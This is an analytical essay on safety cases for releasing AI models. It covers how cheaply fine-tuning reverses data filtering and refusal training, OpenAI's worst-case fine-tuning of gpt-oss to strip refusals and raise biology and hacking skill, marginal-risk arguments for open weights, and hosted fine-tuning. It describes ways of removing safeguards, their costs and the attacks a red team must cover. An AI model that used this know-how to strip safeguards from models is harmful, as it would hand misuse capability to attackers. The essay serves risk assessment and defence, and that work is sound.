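The computing for ten thousand steps is cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that someone with a suitable dataset could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100.

Their own experiment used models of proteins instead of ordinary language. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins, then fine-tuned them on the excluded proteins. Even the largest model recovered its lost performance for less than $80 of computing. The missing data was easy to get because most of the relevant protein sequences are public.

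The compute needed to reverse the filtering did rise with model size, which is encouraging. Restoring language-modelling performance took 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of calculations) for the 650-million-parameter model and 14 to 24 for the 3-billion-parameter one. That is three to six times as much compute for a model 4.6 times as large, so compute rose roughly in proportion to size. If the $100 estimate for 6.9 billion parameters grew at the same rate, reversing the filtering would cost about $14,500 at one trillion parameters, still within the $30,000 budget of a novice in the misuse safety case. This extrapolates a long way from small models of a different kind, but it shows that filtering alone is far from a strong financial barrier.

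In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) made filtering more precise by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, with medicine standing in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. For document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. These ratios measure how much filtering held the model back, and they greatly overstate how hard the filtering is to reverse. Still, an attacker needed 13 times as much fine-tuning data after token filtering as after RMU, a standard unlearning method.

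The newest method combines filtering with suppression. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical documents, but used some of them during training to make the model worse at medicine. Every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the direction that increased the model's error on those documents. They then counted how many million tokens of medical text an attacker needed to bring each model level with an unfiltered one:

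| Method | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning (RMU) | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 | 2.09 |

At the larger size, suppression made the attack take about 20 times as long as filtering alone did. It had little effect on general text but somewhat weakened the model in biology, the neighbouring subject. The trend with size is the most encouraging result in this line of research. But an H100, a common AI chip, could still do the two million tokens of fine-tuning in under a minute, by the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter per token.

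That figure doesn't show that suppression is weaker than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, which withstood 305 million tokens of fine-tuning. Glarou and Jaggi used a much smaller model, a different subject and a different definition of recovery. Nobody seems to have tested suppression on a model large enough to be dangerous.

### What a durability claim has to state

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) accept in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. At most, a developer can aim to make this too burdensome. A safety case that claims a safeguard "survives fine-tuning" therefore needs to specify how much fine-tuning, and by whom.

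Qi and colleagues suggest the example of burglar-resistant safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Nobody takes this to mean that the safe is impossible to open. For a model, a similar claim could take this form:

```
For every attack in set A that costs no more than B,
the model's dangerous capability after the attack stays below c.
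```

The developer has to justify all three terms. The level c is where the model starts to give meaningful help with the harm. If the developer has only the model's scores on multiple-choice questions, it also has to explain how those scores relate to real help.

Set A should include the attacks that have broken earlier defences: repeated runs with different random orders, many learning rates, LoRA as well as full fine-tuning, and harmless data. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who run a model themselves can also manipulate its prompts or internal activations, which takes far fewer resources than fine-tuning. For a filtered model, the set also needs attacks that supply the missing information, both alone and after fine-tuning.

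The definition of a successful attack is debatable. Hossain and colleagues excluded attacks that badly damaged general ability, which makes sense if the attacker wants a useful assistant. But an attacker with one purpose might accept a model that had become bad at history and mathematics, so a safety case should measure the dangerous skill directly.

The tests should also go beyond budget B, to show whether the protection would fail soon after it. *TamperTest*, a testing framework presented in 2026, follows a model through the whole fine-tuning run and summarises its resistance in one number, which is useful for comparing defences. A safety case also needs the first point at which the model crosses c, because earlier resistance does not help once the attacker has trained past that point.

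Even careful testing gives only an upper limit on what an attacker must spend to remove a safeguard. If the cheapest successful attack a red team finds costs $50,000, a cheaper one may still exist. A claim that the safeguard survives fine-tuning is therefore only as reliable as the team's attempts to break it.

### Whose budget counts

Besides computing, an attacker needs good data, which O'Brien and colleagues think may be the main obstacle. The fairly harmless biology collection they used for their attacks belongs to a set of datasets and tests that cost over $200,000 to make. Collecting truly dangerous material would probably require expert help, which might put the attack out of reach of most novices. A developer could include this obstacle in its safety argument, but it would have to show that no suitable dataset is already public, which would be difficult for viral proteins.

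Removing a safeguard also takes skill, but that barrier may not last. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI agents will take over more of the engineering, which would leave money as the main barrier.

The budget B should reflect the resources of the most capable person or group likely to share an altered model, not those of a single novice, because whoever removes a safeguard can publish the result. People already publish models with their refusals removed. If a well-funded laboratory or a government is likely to share such a model, even a very good safeguard may not meet the standard.

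### A claim that weakens with time

The Forum post adds the problem of falling prices. If the cost of an attack falls by a factor of r each year, then:

```
cost after t years = cost today / r^t
```

The post uses an r of about 1.4 if only hardware improves and about 4.2 if training methods improve too. Over three years, costs would fall by a factor of 2.7 at the slower rate and 74 at the faster one.

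For the cost of removing a safeguard to stay above a novice's $30,000 budget for three years, it would have to be about $82,000 today at the slower rate of decline, or $2.2 million at the faster rate. A removal cost of $1 million today would fall to $30,000 after about ten years at the slower rate, or two and a half years at the faster one.

The faster rate may be too pessimistic because it includes savings from better ways to train a new model, and someone who fine-tunes a released model can't use all of them. The price of expert-written data also need not fall along with the price of chips. But the faster rate is relevant to someone who gets around the safeguard by training a similar model from scratch. Once that becomes cheaper than removing the safeguard, making removal even harder adds no protection.

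A durability claim therefore needs an end date as well as a budget. The developer of a hosted model could repeat the tests before that date and strengthen the safeguard or withdraw the model, but public copies of released weights will still exist when the claim expires. The Forum post describes durable safeguards as a way to gain time for other defences. A developer that relies on a durable safeguard should say which defences will be ready, and when.

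### Is data filtering a safeguard or a route to inability?

Refusal training keeps a model from using an ability it has, while filtering tries to prevent the ability from developing. Filtering therefore seems to belong with inability arguments. O'Brien and colleagues also make this connection, arguing that if a model still can't do something after varied attempts to alter it, that is good evidence that it lacks the ability.

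Fine-tuning a model on unrelated data is a practical way to test whether knowledge is missing or only suppressed. It restored most of what RepNoise and TAR had supposedly removed, so those methods work as safeguards on knowledge that is still there. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* still lacked the filtered knowledge after training on Wikipedia, which suggests that much of it was missing. A developer that filters its training data is therefore better off arguing that the model lacks the capability than that a safeguard will stay in place.

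That choice also makes the test harder, because an inability argument has to hold even when people retrain the model and give it documents to read. If $100 and an available dataset restore the ability, the model is only as unable as a person who hasn't yet read the textbook. The argument could still work if the dataset is very hard to get, or if the model is too weak to use the information. O'Brien and colleagues did not have to address whether a model could use the information, because their models were much less capable than the leading models of their size.

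Filtering may also do little against some kinds of harm. Casper and colleagues find that it works best when a developer removes a whole field of science or engineering. It has worked less well against toxic language or compliance with harmful requests, and one attempt was ineffective on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model. It is unclear whether filtering can limit hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A developer that removed everything useful for finding security flaws would probably also make its model worse at fixing them.

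## What argument can justify wider access once safeguards no longer count?

A developer that can no longer rely on refusals, classifiers or bans has three other arguments, none of which needs a working safeguard. It can try to show that the model couldn't cause serious harm whatever anyone trained it to do, that releasing it adds little to what people can already download, or that society can cope with the misuse and may even benefit from the release.

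### Inability, tested by making the model dangerous

OpenAI tried the inability argument in August 2025, when it published the weights of gpt-oss. Before the release, it trained the model to be as dangerous as it could and measured the result. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain that developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, although an attacker can retrain it.

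They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect harmful data, and a budget of at least a million dollars for computing. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The researchers then played the part with OpenAI's own best methods of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the successful attempts. They worked on the larger of the two gpt-oss models in three ways:

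1. To remove refusals, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability.
2. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser while it reasoned and gave it public and internal sets of biology questions. They also had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into laboratory protocols, and trained gpt-oss to find them. Early experiments had shown that debugging protocols was the skill in which models were furthest behind human experts.
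3. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles where the player breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a command line, hacking tools and a browser that blocked sites with solutions.

The researchers compared the biology model with three open models and with a version of o3 that did not refuse. OpenAI had judged o3, a closed model, to be below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. If the most dangerous version of gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it should also be below High.

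| Biology test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | 80% | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Written answers on the stages of creating a threat | About 20% | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
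| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | Set by 12 scientists with doctorates | Worse | Clearly better than the others |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

The cybersecurity training achieved very little. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, every model scored zero without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed through general incompetence, such as giving up too early or wasting time on slow commands. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching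 a private copy of a program for flaws could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area.

This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, but the margin in biology was small. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed the study's methods, describes o3 as close to the High threshold. On OpenAI's earlier biology tests, o3 had beaten the experts on three of four and fallen short only on ProtocolQA. Much therefore depended on that test, and an early version of it overstated models' scores. OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models.

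METR also asked what would count as High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. A claim that a model stays below level c after any attack within budget B needs a stated c. OpenAI described the attacks and the budget in useful detail, but outsiders can't check how close the model came to the threshold.

METR's review was also limited. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, but METR's table adds up to eight.

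### Attackers with more time and better methods

The result of an inability test on a hosted model has to hold only until the next test, but a test done before the weights are released has to cover everything outsiders will try for as long as the model is worth using.

OpenAI's staff probably did at least as well as most attackers could have done in 2025, because they knew the model better than anyone and had data that a novice could not have put together. They also tried simpler methods, but letting many copies of the model vote on an answer did not help in biology, and none of the extra methods they tried in cybersecurity added more than four percentage points.

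Wallace and colleagues nevertheless acknowledge what they may have missed. Their training sets were fairly small, and the hacking set contained no real undiscovered flaws. They used simple tools, although other researchers had better results with software that splits a task among several agents. They also did not train the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data.

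The study did not cover better-funded groups. In METR's example, no one has to be both rich and malicious. A biology start-up retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights, which other people develop further.

Falling prices widen the gap between the test and later attacks. If prices fall by a factor of 1.4 or 4.2 a year, the rates discussed for durable safeguards, what $1 million buys in three years would cost $2.7 million or $74 million today. A developer that wants its test to cover an attacker with $1 million three years from now would have to spend that much, and still could not use methods that nobody has invented yet.

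Testing at several budgets would help. If the model's dangerous skill stops improving well before the largest budget, an attacker with somewhat more money will probably gain little. If the skill is still improving at the largest budget, the developer has found only a lower limit on what the model can learn. *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, in which Thinking Machines offers researchers up to $50,000 in computing credits, describes the relationship between an attacker's resources and the resulting risk as poorly understood.

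The claim doesn't have to hold forever, because attackers have little reason to spend money on the old model once a better open one exists. Few people planning a cyberattack in late 2026 would start from gpt-oss when they could download GLM-5.3.

New kinds of attack are harder for an inability argument to cover. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out such an argument for hacking. For known types of attack, the developer shows that the model fails tasks that stand in for the easiest attacks. It can't do this for attacks it hasn't thought of, so the template relies on monitoring how people use the system, revising the safety case when something new appears, and responding effectively. After a weight release, the developer can still follow news of attacks, but it can't watch the model in use or withdraw it, so this part of the argument also depends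 on access. Goemans and colleagues accept that an open release may need more foresight and more thorough risk modelling.

### Low marginal risk and the Inkling release

If a developer can't show that its model is harmless, it can still argue that attackers gain nothing new from it. The baseline for uplift was a world without any assistant, while marginal risk starts from the world as it is:

```
marginal risk = risk with the model − risk with everything already available
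```

A model can have high uplift and almost no marginal risk, if an equally dangerous one is already public.

Thinking Machines relied on this argument when it released the weights of Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, on 15 July 2026. The company explains that neither Inkling nor the smaller Inkling-Small was among the most capable models, so the main question was whether their release would materially add to the risk from existing open models.

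The company's own tests covered three areas. The first was knowledge of weapons and hacking, and whether the models could put it to practical use. The second was general misuse, including misuse of the models as agents with tools. For the third, the company paired harmful requests with harmless lookalikes, as text, images and audio, in 17 languages. Both models did about as well as other open models in all three areas.

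Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users, and Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage. Only FAR.AI examined the risks of weapons and cyberattacks, which matter most for a misuse safety case.

Thinking Machines ran a fine-tuning study to find the worst its models could do. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions variants with suppressed refusals, which the company used to estimate what the model could do without safeguards. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

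The published scores for general ability support this. On every capability test where the model card lists other open models, at least one of them beat Inkling. The table shows some of the results.

| Test | Inkling | Best other open model listed | Best closed model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 63.8% | 82.7% (GLM-5.2) | 89.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Pro) | 54.3% | 62.1% (GLM-5.2) | 80.0% (Claude Fable 5) |
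| Hard exam questions, text only (HLE) | 29.7% | 40.1% (GLM-5.2) | 53.3% (Claude Fable 5) |
| Resisting adversarial requests (FORTRESS) | 78.0% | 77.6% (Nemotron 3 Ultra) | 96.0% (Claude Fable 5) |

The last row shows that Inkling resisted misuse slightly better than any other open model in the comparison, but this counts for little here because a hostile user can train that resistance away. The model card gives no scores for skill at weapons-related tasks or hacking, so a reader has to infer these from general ability or trust the company's conclusion. The card lists no other open model for audio.

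A model weaker than the best open model could still add risk if it were much easier to run or adapt, so Thinking Machines also considered Inkling's accessibility, customisation and handling of several media. Inkling is hard to run at home because even the compressed version needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory, which means several expensive data-centre chips.

Comparing models has an advantage over estimating risk directly. Nobody knows exactly how a score on a biology test relates to the chance of an attack, but if two models take the same test, much of that uncertainty affects both equally. The comparison still has to be fair. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm but not the other open models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, which is a safer error in a safety argument than understating it.

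### The rising baseline

Judging each release by its marginal risk can let total risk grow, because every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose a developer may release a model if it adds no more than 0.03 successful attacks a year. Twenty-five releases that each added 0.02 would all pass, but together they would add 0.5, the same uplift that an assistant without safeguards caused in the invented example used for the misuse safety case.

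Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of open releases could gradually reach High or worse without any single large step, so they recommend considering absolute risk as well. Noise in the tests makes this drift easier to miss. A gain of 3 to 5 points, like the one SecureBio measured, is small enough to count as no significant advance, but five such gains would add up to 15 to 25 points.

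The baseline is also rising quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gives the new model 31 points on the testing company's index of general ability, 18 more than Inkling-Small, which Thinking Machines had first shown less than four months earlier. On a test of automating work tasks, the score rose from 5% to 46%.

CFG criticised the gpt-oss decision on similar grounds, calling the comparison a moving target that depended on OpenAI's internal framework and lacked external oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests. CFG's point about oversight is slightly unfair, given METR's review, but METR could only advise.

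Developers who use this argument can reply that refusing to release a model does not lower the baseline. If GLM-5.2 was already public when Inkling came out, an attacker could download GLM-5.2 whatever Thinking Machines decided. This reply is right for a model that is clearly behind those already public, which is why the argument works for Inkling. It doesn't help a developer whose model would be the best available, and it becomes circular if each developer justifies a release by predicting that another will soon release something similar.

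Comparing test scores on the day of release also understates what a release contributes, because it leaves out how open models help other developers build the next ones. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), Thinking Machines trained Inkling partly on data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5.

A better reply is to keep the marginal test and add a fixed limit on total uplift. If the limit in the example were 0.1, the first five releases would be acceptable and the sixth would not, however small its own contribution. But the sixth developer may have done nothing worse than the other five, and it would have to estimate absolute risk, which the marginal test was supposed to avoid.

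Developers should also include a closed model in the baseline only to the extent that attackers can use it. Otherwise a developer could point to a well-guarded commercial model that can plan a cyberattack and claim that its own unguarded model adds no risk. Wallace and colleagues used o3 without refusals as a stand-in for what people might get through jailbreaks. This is reasonable as a test of inability but too generous as a baseline for marginal risk.

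Even a strict baseline includes other developers' mistakes, so the least careful developer effectively sets the standard for all the others. GLM-5.3's weights, for example, remain available even if publishing them was a mistake, and anyone with a model no better at hacking can now show low marginal risk.

### What society can absorb

The remaining argument is that the harm will stay tolerable even though people will misuse the model. In the uplift model, society's defences can reduce either *D*, the damage from a successful attack, or *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Backups and emergency plans reduce *D*. Patching software reduces *p*, as does screening orders for synthetic DNA, which stops some people from getting the material they need.

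In the example, good safeguards cut uplift from 0.5 to 0.02. Without them, damage per attack has to fall by 96% to give the same result. A defence that stops attempts whether or not the attacker used AI has to stop 96% of them. Several defences can also achieve this together. If one stops 80% of attempts and another independently reduces the damage from the rest by 80%, uplift falls to 0.02. A 96% reduction is a lot to ask of outside institutions, but a developer can test that figure.

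CFG proposes stronger cybersecurity standards for critical infrastructure and more rigorous DNA screening. It also cites the scientific board that advises the international chemical weapons watchdog and NATO's cyber defence centre as models for spotting new threats early. The existence of such bodies is weak evidence for a safety case. A developer would need to know, for example, how many DNA suppliers screen their orders and how often they catch a disguised test order, or how long hospitals and power companies take to install an urgent patch. These figures would need to describe the defences in place at release, since attackers can act before planned improvements are made.

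The developer also controls none of these defences. Clymer and colleagues could use the developer's own policies to support the claim that safeguards stay in place. The corresponding claim here, that these defences will stay in place, depends on thousands of companies and agencies, any of which may cut its budget next year.

Benefits to defenders can enter the same calculation if they reduce the same harm, for example if security teams use the released model to fix flaws. In the example, an attempt had a 1% chance of success without AI and 6% with an unguarded assistant. If the fixes stopped half of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, the chance would fall to 3% and uplift would fall from 0.5 to 0.2. The fixes would have to stop about 83% of those attempts to cancel the added risk completely, and if they stopped more, the risk would be lower than it was without AI.

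However, the developer can count only the repairs that would not have happened without wider access. If a closed programme already gives the model to the largest software companies, the added benefit of a public release comes from the smaller defenders that the programme leaves out. There may be many of them, but they also tend to be the slowest to find and install patches.

It might be possible to train a model to help defenders more than attackers. Thinking Machines suggests that skills such as detecting attacks and strengthening systems may help defenders more, while writing exploits and avoiding detection help attackers. Researchers would test this by training a model on defensive skills and measuring how much each side gained. The company also wants to know whether any advantage for defenders is real or comes only from suppressing offensive abilities that an attacker could restore. So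 far this is a hypothesis in a call for research proposals, so a safety case can't rely on it.

Other benefits, such as privacy, lower costs and less concentration of power, don't reduce the number of successful attacks, but they may still be good reasons to accept some risk. Goemans and colleagues leave these benefits out of the safety case because they assume that whoever sets the acceptable level of risk has already taken them into account. This prevents a developer from counting the same benefit twice, once to justify a higher threshold and again to reduce its estimate of the risk. But someone has to set the threshold, and a developer that will profit from the release is badly placed to do so.

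### Staged release as a source of evidence

A developer that is unsure can widen access gradually. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, publishing larger versions over nine months while it looked for signs of misuse. Thinking Machines now proposes a similar approach, with monitored API access, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders as possible stages. It wants developers to choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each step. Thinking Machines acknowledges that defenders learn by working with capable models, but that every widening of access also lets in more people who might misuse them.

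Releasing a model in stages can produce useful evidence. Customers may discover abilities that the developer's tests missed, and hosted fine-tuning shows what thousands of people can train the model to do. Defenders also get time to prepare, though it may be short. Thinking Machines allowed only about a week between the two stages for Inkling 2 Small. A week is long enough to finish a red-team exercise, but too short to observe how people use a model over months.

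Seeing little misuse while access is monitored is poor evidence that unmonitored access will be safe. People who plan serious harm have good reason to avoid a service that identifies them and records their requests. Those who do try it face classifiers and bans, so they fail partly because of safeguards that the next stage will remove.

Serious attacks are also too rare for their absence to mean much. In the example, even the unguarded assistant led to only 0.6 successful attacks a year. At that rate, a given week has a 99% chance of passing without one. A year without a successful attack would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about three a year, which is five times the rate with no safeguards.

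If a customer trains the model to do something dangerous during a monitored stage, people with the weights will be able to do the same. Such a result can therefore be a reason not to release the weights, but finding no such results can't justify releasing them. The justification still has to come from a worst-case fine-tuning test, a comparison with existing open models, or evidence about society's defences. Developers can use the earlier stages to improve all of these, for instance by giving the red team the best training methods that customers have found.

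### Models near the frontier in late 2026

For hacking, developers of the strongest models can no longer argue that their models lack dangerous abilities. Claude Mythos Preview had already found thousands of previously unknown software flaws by April 2026. In biology, Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High capability in July 2025. They thought even small open models might reach that level if progress continued at a similar pace. The inability argument is still realistic for smaller models, for models whose developers successfully filtered a dangerous subject out of the training data, and for kinds of harm that need skills AI still lacks. In each case the developer has to run the fine-tuning test again, because the gpt-oss results apply to a model that is now far behind.

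The marginal argument fails for these models too, at least if their developers published the weights today. The AI Security Institute found recent open models four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so an open release of the best closed model would give attackers its cyber capabilities about that much sooner. The argument fits models like Inkling 2 Small better. Artificial Analysis expected it to become the highest-scoring open model from outside China, but at least one Chinese model did better in each of the six coding tests that Thinking Machines published. If the same is true of hacking and biology, releasing the weights adds little to what attackers can already do. A developer can't make this argument if its model would take the overall lead among open models, even if the model is well behind the closed ones.

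That leaves society's defences as the only argument for publishing the most capable models, and the prospects differ by type of harm. For software, a developer could give defenders early access, count how many of the flaws the model can find have working patches, and measure how many important systems have installed them. Fixing flaws is harder than finding them, and the 10,000 or more that defenders found with Claude Mythos Preview reduce the chance of an attack only once someone has fixed them. In biology, vaccines, detection and screening take years to improve, while the gap between closed and open models is only months. A developer whose model gives real help with biological weapons is therefore unlikely to be able to make this argument soon. It has a much better case for keeping the model on its own servers, where classifiers, logs and bans still work.

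## Is wider access a change to the system or to its deployment?

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers will still change how people can use it. It may open the service to more users or to another country, exempt some customers from monitoring, or let them fine-tune the model. Each time, it has to decide whether its existing safety case still covers the service. It could decide quickly by asking whether the system has changed or only its deployment, meaning who may use it and how. The developer might then write a new safety case for a new system, but do only a short review for a new deployment. Under such a policy, how much testing it does would depend on whether it classifies fine-tuning access as a change to the system or to its deployment.

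### Where published safety cases put access

Buhl and colleagues want the scope of a safety case to describe both the system and its deployment context. They list safeguards under the system, along with the model's architecture and training. They put the choice between releasing the weights and offering only an API under deployment context. They sort later changes the same way. Their examples are fine-tuning after release, which changes the system, and expanding access, which changes the deployment context.

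Hosted fine-tuning fits both examples, because the developer expands access by letting customers fine-tune. The paper's definitions don't settle the question either. Development includes fine-tuning a system and applying safeguards to it, while deployment means releasing it to certain users, whether through an API or by publishing the weights. A provider of hosted fine-tuning therefore lets customers do part of the development after deployment has begun. The table summarising Buhl and colleagues' sketch also puts safeguards and access under a single heading, "system specification".

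This loose sorting does little harm in their scheme, because they ask the developer to state which changes of either kind the existing case covers and which require an update. A developer could write that new users need no update but fine-tuning access does, without classifying either change.

The developer still has to choose good triggers. The sketch includes a buffer for additional training, set at 10% of the computing used in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Its imaginary model has one trillion parameters and took 10^26 calculations to pre-train, so the buffer would be 10^25. Training that model for ten passes on 100 harmful examples of 500 tokens each would take about 3 × 10^18 calculations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. That is roughly a three-millionth of the buffer, yet 100 examples were enough to remove nearly all refusals from the much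 smaller models that Zhang, He and colleagues tested. The buffer makes sense in the sketch because the sketch's inability argument doesn't depend on refusals. In a safeguard-based case, customers' fine-tuning would almost never set off the same trigger.

Clymer and colleagues, in their 2024 framework, separate the system from its deployment differently. The developer first defines a "macrosystem", the collection of AI models, ordinary software and people that it wants to deploy. Their example includes millions of copies of GPT-4, the contractors who review flagged answers, and the procedures for restricting the deployment. The deployment setting is whatever the macrosystem interacts with, such as users and online services. Classifiers, logs and reviewers are therefore all part of the system, so removing any of them changes it.

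Customers' conduct, however, is part of the deployment setting. The claim that companies with fine-tuning access will follow the terms of service is a deployment assumption, which the developer justifies before turning to the AI's behaviour. Clymer and colleagues reserve this step for claims that don't depend on how the AI behaves. Fine-tuning makes this separation hard to maintain, because a customer can obey every term and still accidentally weaken the model's refusals. The developer's evidence about the model would then be out of date even though the assumption about customers was true.

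The framework is clearer about released weights. Any control argument depends on the weights being secured, so a developer that publishes its weights can't make one. The framework also attributes a catastrophe to the macrosystem if it would have been unlikely without AI systems that "are part of or originate from" it. An altered copy of the model on someone else's computer is no longer part of the macrosystem, but it originated from it, so the developer's safety case has to cover that copy.

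In their template for an inability argument about hacking, Goemans and colleagues also put the choice between an API and open source under deployment context. But one branch of the argument depends on that choice because it relies on a protocol for taking the model offline quickly in an emergency. They list two "defeaters" for this branch, meaning reasons why the claim might fail despite the evidence. Monitoring may not catch harm from downstream use of an open model in time, and developers have strong commercial incentives not to withdraw a product, which can weaken the claim even for a hosted model.

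Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "deployment mitigations" for measures that keep bad actors from reaching dangerous capabilities through the intended APIs. The category includes refusal training, even though the developer builds it into the weights. The paper classes limits on fine-tuning as access restrictions. For example, a customer might have to submit a dataset to an internal team, which would do the training and test the result before handing it back.

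For Shah and colleagues, a change to deployment can be significant. They argue that a developer can assess misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, by examining the model alone, but must consider the broader deployment context to assess misuse. They also list three routes by which an attacker might reach a dangerous capability: an ordinary API, a fine-tuning API, and a way around APIs altogether, such as stealing the weights. Red-teaming only the ordinary API covers one of these routes, so the developer needs new tests before it opens another.

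### The case for each label

The main reason to call wider access a deployment change is that allowing fine-tuning or publishing a model changes permissions but leaves every parameter of the original the same. Test results about what the model knows are still valid. The label also separates the developer's decision to grant access from a customer's decision to train the model to do harm. And it keeps the number of safety cases manageable at a company that may adjust permissions every week.

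The reasoning works well for an inability argument, which already allows for the widest permissions possible.

In a safeguard-based case, however, the developer has assessed a model together with its safeguards. The red team in the misuse safety case measured how long it takes to get answers from an assistant protected by classifiers, bans and daily patches. Removing those measures leaves the parameters unchanged, but the red team's result no longer applies. Hosted fine-tuning changes the parameters too. Each job produces a new, untested model, and repeated runs by Cao and colleagues showed that the same data can produce models with quite different refusal rates. These are good reasons to call wider access a system change.

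Releasing a model's weights publicly adds a second system alongside the developer's hosted service. The hosted service may continue unchanged, with the same model, classifiers and staff. The second system consists of the weights and has no server-side safeguards. The old safety case might still be correct about the hosted service, but it would matter much less because anyone the service blocks could download the model instead.

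Applying the system label strictly also causes problems for routine updates. The developer in the misuse safety case patches its model and classifiers every 24 hours. If every patch created a new system that needed a new safety case, the developer would have to write 365 safety cases a year, which would give it a good reason to patch less often.

### Treating permission and tuning separately

A compromise is to count granting fine-tuning access as a change to the deployment, and each resulting tuned model as a change to the system. This describes the events accurately and fits the examples in Buhl and colleagues' paper.

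It can also work in practice on a hosted service, where the provider would review the decision to offer fine-tuning just once, then test each variant before serving it. A company with 10,000 fine-tuning jobs a year couldn't write a safety case for each, but it could write a single case that states which tests every variant must pass.

When the developer grants access, no tuned model exists yet, so reviewers who considered only the permission would find an unchanged system with more privileges. A hosted provider can partly make up for this by testing the tuned models later, although the best auditor described earlier missed more than 40% of hostile variants. With public weights, the developer cannot count on testing them later, because other people make the tuned models and don't have to report them. It would therefore have to assess, before the release, the most dangerous model that anyone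 could make from the weights, and after that assessment there would be no benefit in separating the permission from the tuning.

In a related criticism, the safety engineering researchers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the AI literature ties safety cases too closely to the decision to deploy, while engineers in other fields maintain them from the start of development until decommissioning. They object to separate cases for separate stages, such as one for pre-training, because the stages affect one another. Permissions and tuned models also affect one another. Maintaining a safety case until decommissioning is hard when weights are public, since a developer can't decommission copies it doesn't hold.

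### Classing a change by the claims it leaves unsupported

The developer could instead ask which claims in its safety case lose their support, as in the damage phase of Kelly and McDermid's method, without classifying wider access as a change to the system or to its deployment. If no claim loses its support, the safety case still holds.

Under this approach, the same change can affect different safety arguments differently. Fine-tuning access leaves a well-tested inability argument intact, but in a safeguard-based case it removes the support for C3, the claim that the safeguards will stay in place. We can't capture this difference with a fixed label such as "system change" or "deployment change", because the change is the same in both cases.

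The approach depends heavily on how well the developer wrote the original case. Suppose the developer assumed, without writing it down, that only its own staff would choose the training data. When it later offers fine-tuning, it could search the case's claims and find none about training data. It could easily overlook a new pathway to harm for the same reason, unless the case includes a claim that the new pathway would contradict. The misuse safety case includes such a claim, C1, which states that there is only one dangerous pathway.

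The company that wants to make the change also has a conflict of interest, because it decides which claims the change affects and saves money if it decides that none are affected. An outside reviewer can check that decision only if the company shares the full argument. Labels are cruder, but an outsider can at least see whether a company has published its weights.

### Five changes under four rules

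The developer in the misuse safety case offers its assistant through an API and depends on safeguards. The table applies four possible rules to this developer, and each cell shows whether the rule would require a new assessment.

| Change | Only if parameters change | If the model or its safeguards change | Permission and tuned models separately | If claims lose support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More users | No | No | Review of access | Only if attempts at harm exceed the estimate |
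| A new country | No | No | Review of access | Only if safeguards work less well there, or attempts rise |
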